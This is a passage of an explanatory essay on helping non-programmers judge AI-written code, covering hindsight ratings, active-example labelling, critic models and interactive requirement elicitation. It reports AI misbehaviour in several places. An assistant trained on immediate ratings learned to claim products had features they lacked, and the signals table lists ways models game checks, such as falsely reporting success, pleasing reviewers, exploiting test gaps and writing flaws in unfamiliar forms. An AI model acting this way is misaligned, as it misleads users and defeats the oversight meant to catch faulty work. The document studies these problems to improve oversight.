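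The main experiments used a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which models had it. A large language model played the customer, chose a product and rated the conversation. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer gave the rating right after choosing. Under RLHS, the customer first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

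Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real value of the customers' decisions fell. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and the value of the decisions.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of trained model with 200 people recruited online. Each participant rated the assistant twice on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the two ratings, those who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirement. The researchers scored each decision −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

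| Result | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. People could judge the advice well only after they saw the result, but they did not need to become experts on televisions to do so.

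The shop owner could benefit in the same way. A simulation might run her booking page through a month of appointments, with two customers choosing the same slot at once and a stranger opening the customer list. She would immediately understand why the stranger's access matters and would take it into account in her rating. She could also better judge how much inconvenience the login is worth.

The method is harder to apply to code than to shopping. In the shopping study, the customers had stated their requirement and the researchers had a table with the right answer, but no such table exists for a new program. If the simulation's builders do not think of a stranger opening the list, the owner will see a month of successful bookings and may approve the page more confidently than before. Liang and colleagues prove that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI's own imperfect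 picture of the world, provided the advice being evaluated does not influence them. That condition prevents the AI from using its advice to distort the outcomes, but it does not add events that the simulation leaves out.

### Comparing the signals

The table starts with the signals that depend most on the user's competence. Those lower down depend more on reviewers, test writers, or whoever investigates failures.

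| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Who can game it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestion | Code that looks useful at once | Faults that take reading or testing to find | The model, by offering short fragments | Within seconds |
| Kept edit | Code that users see no reason to remove | Faults that users do not notice | The model, where users do not read the code | Often within an hour |
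| Complaint in a follow-up message | Visible failures and misunderstandings | Invisible faults, and users who leave without complaining | The model, by falsely reporting success | Minutes to days |
| Rating after simulated consequences | Harm that users recognise once they see it | Events that the simulation leaves out | The model, if its answer can influence the simulation | When the simulation ends |
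| Merge | Code that a reviewer accepts | Whatever the reviewer does not check | The model, by pleasing reviewers; staff, by splitting up their work | Hours to weeks |
| Revert or correction | Faults that somebody has found | Faults that nobody has found yet | Staff, by repairing faults without a formal revert | Days to months |
| Automatic test | Errors in the cases it covers | Untested cases and poor readability | The model, through gaps in the tests | Usually within minutes |
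| Security scan | Known dangerous patterns | Unfamiliar flaws and rules missing outside the code | The model, by writing a flaw in an unfamiliar form | Usually within minutes |
| Outage or break-in | Serious failures in real use | Failures that nobody notices or traces | The company, by recording fewer incidents | Days to years |
| Running cost | Wasteful code under real use | Faults that cost nothing to run | The model, by leaving out useful checks | With the next bill, or after the program has grown |

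## Helping non-experts judge code

The third remedy, besides weighting experts' ratings and training on outcomes, is to ask non-programmers narrower questions that they can answer. The repair-shop owner, for example, can't rate her booking page well because she doesn't know what it shows to strangers, but she could easily say what should appear when someone who has not logged in opens the web address of the customer list.

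Verifying a program requires knowing how it behaves on every input, but a person who knows only what the program is for can say what should happen on one input. A computer can then run the program on that input and compare the result with her answer.

### Choosing a result instead of a program

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a system on this principle to match plain-English requests with the right database queries, written in a language called SQL. OpenAI's early Codex language model proposes up to 16 candidate queries with a probability for each. The system then looks for a small invented database on which the candidates return different results, and a person who cannot read SQL picks the right result.

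One request in the paper is for the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. Suppose there are three candidate queries, with starting probabilities invented for this example. Query A returns the first names that appear in both a list of cat owners and a list of dog owners. Query B correctly finds individual students who own both animals. Query C returns every student who owns either animal. In the test database, Alice Jones owns a dog, Alice Smith owns a cat, Ben owns both and Carla owns a cat.

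| Query | Starting probability | Result | Probability after the person picks "Ben" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Alice, Ben | 13% |
| B | 30% | Ben | 82% |
| C | 20% | Alice, Alice, Ben, Carla | 5% |

The system does not rule out A and C, because people make mistakes. It multiplies each query's probability by the chance that the person would give this answer if that query were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people answer correctly 70 percent of the time and otherwise pick at random. With four options, including "none of the above", a person picks the right result with probability 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.075. A second answer that favoured B in the same way would raise B's probability to about 98 percent. The system stops asking once a candidate passes 90 percent.

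The system measures its uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p and chooses the database whose answer should reduce H the most. If people never made mistakes, the database above would provide 1.49 bits of information. A database in which no two students shared a first name would provide only 0.72 bits, because A and B would return the same result. To find this database, the system generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative, and deletes records while trying to preserve the differences in results. The databases that people saw had about eight records on average.

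Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no SQL experience watched a 12-minute video and then worked on 240 requests. They picked the right result 72 percent of the time. Their combined answers led to the correct query for 75 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for Codex's first choice. The database experts who originally labelled these requests also reached 75 percent.

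Two members of the team had set the correct answers using their own system, changing 61 of the experts' 240 labels. This may favour the method, although the corresponding author of the original dataset endorsed the changes. The students also depended on Codex, whose candidates included a correct query for only 88 percent of the requests. Newer models would probably propose better candidates. The study shows that non-programmers can produce good labels, but the team did not retrain a model on those labels to measure how much it would gain.

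### The same method for the booking page

Suppose a model writes several versions of the booking page, and a tool finds that some show the customer list to a logged-out visitor while others show a login form. The owner sees both results and picks the login form. Her choice counts against every version that shows logged-out visitors the list, even if its calendar is tidier.

The new question also removes the bias that owners shared. When they chose between whole pages, only 30 percent picked the sound version, because the defective one looked better. If they answered the question about the stranger as accurately as the students answered theirs, 72 percent would favour the sound version. With β at 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would then write that version about 99 percent of the time. Some owners would still misread the question, but the calendar's appearance would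 no longer cause their mistakes.

Her answer can also serve as an automatic test for later versions of the page. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that proposes a test and asks the user whether a correct program should pass it, fail it, or never receive such an input. TiCoder then uses the answer to remove some candidate programs and rerank the rest. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recounts a small experiment in which 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. Non-programmers might gain less, since they may find the tests harder to read.

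A single example covers only one case. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, therefore ask about general behaviour. If a table has several rows for the same user, for example, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? The answer removes every program that behaves differently on tables of that kind. Their tool, Socrates, favours simple questions that will remove many candidates whatever the user says. The share it is sure to remove is

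1 − (size of the largest group / number of candidates)

If ten candidates divide into groups of four, three and three, any answer removes at least six.

Users answered Socrates's questions 38 percent more accurately than questions from earlier methods. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while earlier methods failed on up to 36 percent of them. The tasks involved transforming tables and structured data, and editing or searching for images, which are much narrower than building a web application. For the booking page, a general question might be "Which pages can anyone open without logging in?"

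### Breaking a program into parts

Wen and Zhong tested a different aid a few months before their study of misleading programs. For *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a language model divide faulty programs into small functions, each with a description of its job, and asked people to repair them. They scored each division by its assistive value:

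assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

A division scores highly if people who start from it improve the program quickly. The model learned from a few examples of divisions that had helped or hindered earlier participants.

Thirty Python programmers spent a total of 177 hours on the study. In the main test, they worked on 30 competition puzzles that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The less skilled group completely repaired 30 percent of the programs without help and 63.3 percent when the programs were divided, slightly more than the 56.7 percent that experts repaired without help. Experts repaired 90 percent of the divided programs. In one case, the division put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing.

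The study used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and even the less skilled participants could solve puzzles of medium difficulty. Wen and colleagues did not study non-programmers or subtle errors that people tend to overlook, leaving both to future work. They found that people could not predict which of two divisions would help them more, choosing correctly only 49.5 percent of the time. A developer should therefore measure whether an aid improves people's judgement instead of asking them which aid they prefer.

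*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for readers who know no programming language. It translates code into structured English by mostly fixed rules, because a loose summary can leave out the detail that is wrong. A language model then compares the translation with the user's request and highlights suspicious lines. Two experienced programmers judged that the translation would expose 156 of 191 faults in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7. Nearly half of these faults arose because the request did not specify something, such as whether to drop certain records.

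The complete method, which also includes automatic checks, raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent across the team's tests. How many of the faults a non-programmer would notice unaided is less certain, because programmers made that judgement. Virk and Liu found that separating an explanation's steps and listing alternatives could help non-programmers, who often still struggled.

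### Critic models

A critic model reads a program and describes its faults, which gives the rater specific claims to consider. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model, CriticGPT, to do this. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

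The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63 percent of cases involving naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it reported nonexistent bugs more often. Contractors who worked from its critiques were more thorough than contractors alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

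The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. Part of this difference arises because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

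These results all come from short programs and experienced raters. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on assisted ratings writes better code, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings.

OpenAI has since applied automatic review to real projects, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions cannot reveal faults that both the model and the developers missed. Trębacz also named two new risks, that developers may rely too much on the reviewer and that models may learn to game its checks.

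The shop owner would understand a warning that strangers can read her customer list, but she could not confirm it from the code. If she believed every warning, her ratings would add nothing to the critic's opinion, which the developer could train on without asking her. A warning is more useful to her if it includes a step she can try, such as opening a link in a browser where she is not logged in.

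### Asking before the code exists

Users can also make decisions before there is any code to judge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) divide a request for a website into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user selects or ranks options, or says she doesn't care or doesn't know. Her answers shape later questions, and at the end the system writes a document listing the site's requirements.

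The team derived 37 target documents from real websites and measured what share of each target's requirements the system's document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54 percent is for Gemini and compares the tree with free conversation. Compared with asking no questions, the gain was 19 percent for Gemini and under 4 percent for Claude. In these tests, a language model that had the target document played the user. Only one real non-expert took part, working through ten cases, and the scores rose as that person made more decisions.

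Zhou and colleagues also trained the agent that asks the questions. With a reward that fell whenever the simulated user answered "don't care", the agent's average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward for matching the target document, which stands in for an expert's evaluation, raised the score to 0.559. With the user's reward alone, the score for non-functional requirements, a category that normally includes security, fell from 0.539 to 0.522. This fall may be chance, since that category was not part of the training and the fall did not recur when GPT-5 wrote the documents. Still, if an owner says she doesn't care about access rules, the user's reward would train the agent to stop asking about them.

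The method supervises requirements rather than code, so a page can still expose the list even if the owner asked to keep it private. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

### Where assistance can fail

An explanation can make users more trusting without making them more accurate. If a reassuring description leads users who check nothing to approve more code, they approve more faulty code as well as more sound code, so their approval is no better evidence that the code is safe. Explanations that point to evidence can do better. In *XSearch* (2026), developers had to find the one program out of five that matched a request. They were 80 percent accurate when highlighting linked parts of the request to lines of code, compared with 69.5 percent for a group without highlighting. Those developers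 could read the highlighted code, however, so non-experts may not benefit as much.

The helper may also share the generator's errors. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) criticises an earlier tool, ClarifyGPT, for asking questions only when sampled programs differ, because it misses any assumption they all share. If each version of the booking page has a 30 percent chance of exposing the list, five versions will differ on this 83 percent of the time. If the chance is 95 percent, they will differ only 23 percent of the time, so the owner is less likely to be asked about the flaw when nearly every version has it. The ARHF system avoids this problem by deriving inputs from a single program and asking a person to confirm or correct each output, but that person must make more decisions.

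Critics have a similar weakness when they consistently miss the same kind of faulty page. Suppose a critic catches 60 percent of the pages with an open list, raises no false alarms, and decides which pages earn a reward of 1. If its misses are random, training at β = 0.2 reduces the share of faulty pages from 30 to about 2 percent. If it always misses the same kind, the share falls only to about 15 percent, and nearly all the remaining faulty pages are of the kind it misses.

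An experiment with pictures suggests that AI judges can overlook differences that people notice. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people or GPT-5 gave instructions, over 15 rounds, for code that draws an animal. Human raters found that the pictures improved under human guidance and got worse under GPT-5's. GPT-5's ratings showed no significant overall difference, and in early rounds they were higher for the pictures made under its own guidance. People did well here partly because they could see the result, which they can't do with an access rule.

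Somebody also has to think of an input that reveals the flaw. A computer can search small databases automatically, but an application has many more possible inputs, including who sends a request and by what route. A tool that only clicks through the screens would have missed the flaw in Lovable's applications, which an attacker exploits by going directly to the database. A security expert could write standard questions about who may read, change or delete each kind of data, and developers could reuse them for thousands of applications. This would take much less expert time than rating every page.

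Many users may not bother to answer. Some of Zhong's students found the work boring and said they would not do it again, although they were paid and each request took only two to four minutes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who tried to fix a program by pasting in 31 error messages in a row. A product can probably ask the shop owner only one or two questions before she publishes her page, so they should be the ones whose answers matter most. She has more reason to answer them than to give a rating, because her answers improve her own page.

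### Which hidden properties become visible

| Property | A question the owner could answer | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Security | What should a stranger see at this address? | Routes that nobody has tried |
| Correctness on rare inputs | If two customers choose the same slot at once, what should each of them see? | Cases that neither a person nor the search has found |
| Running cost | Is a monthly bill of this size acceptable once there are 20,000 bookings? | Costs that the estimate leaves out |
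| Maintainability | None about the program's output | Tangled or duplicated code |

Zhong's method treats two programs as equivalent if they always return the same results, so it cannot be used to choose the more efficient or readable one. A developer can measure efficiency and show the owner the results. Maintainability is harder to show, because two versions of the booking page can behave identically today even if one will be far more difficult to change next year. The developer could have a coding agent add the same feature to both versions and report what broke, but this would test only the changes that somebody thought to try. Beyond those changes, judging maintainability requires someone who can read the code.
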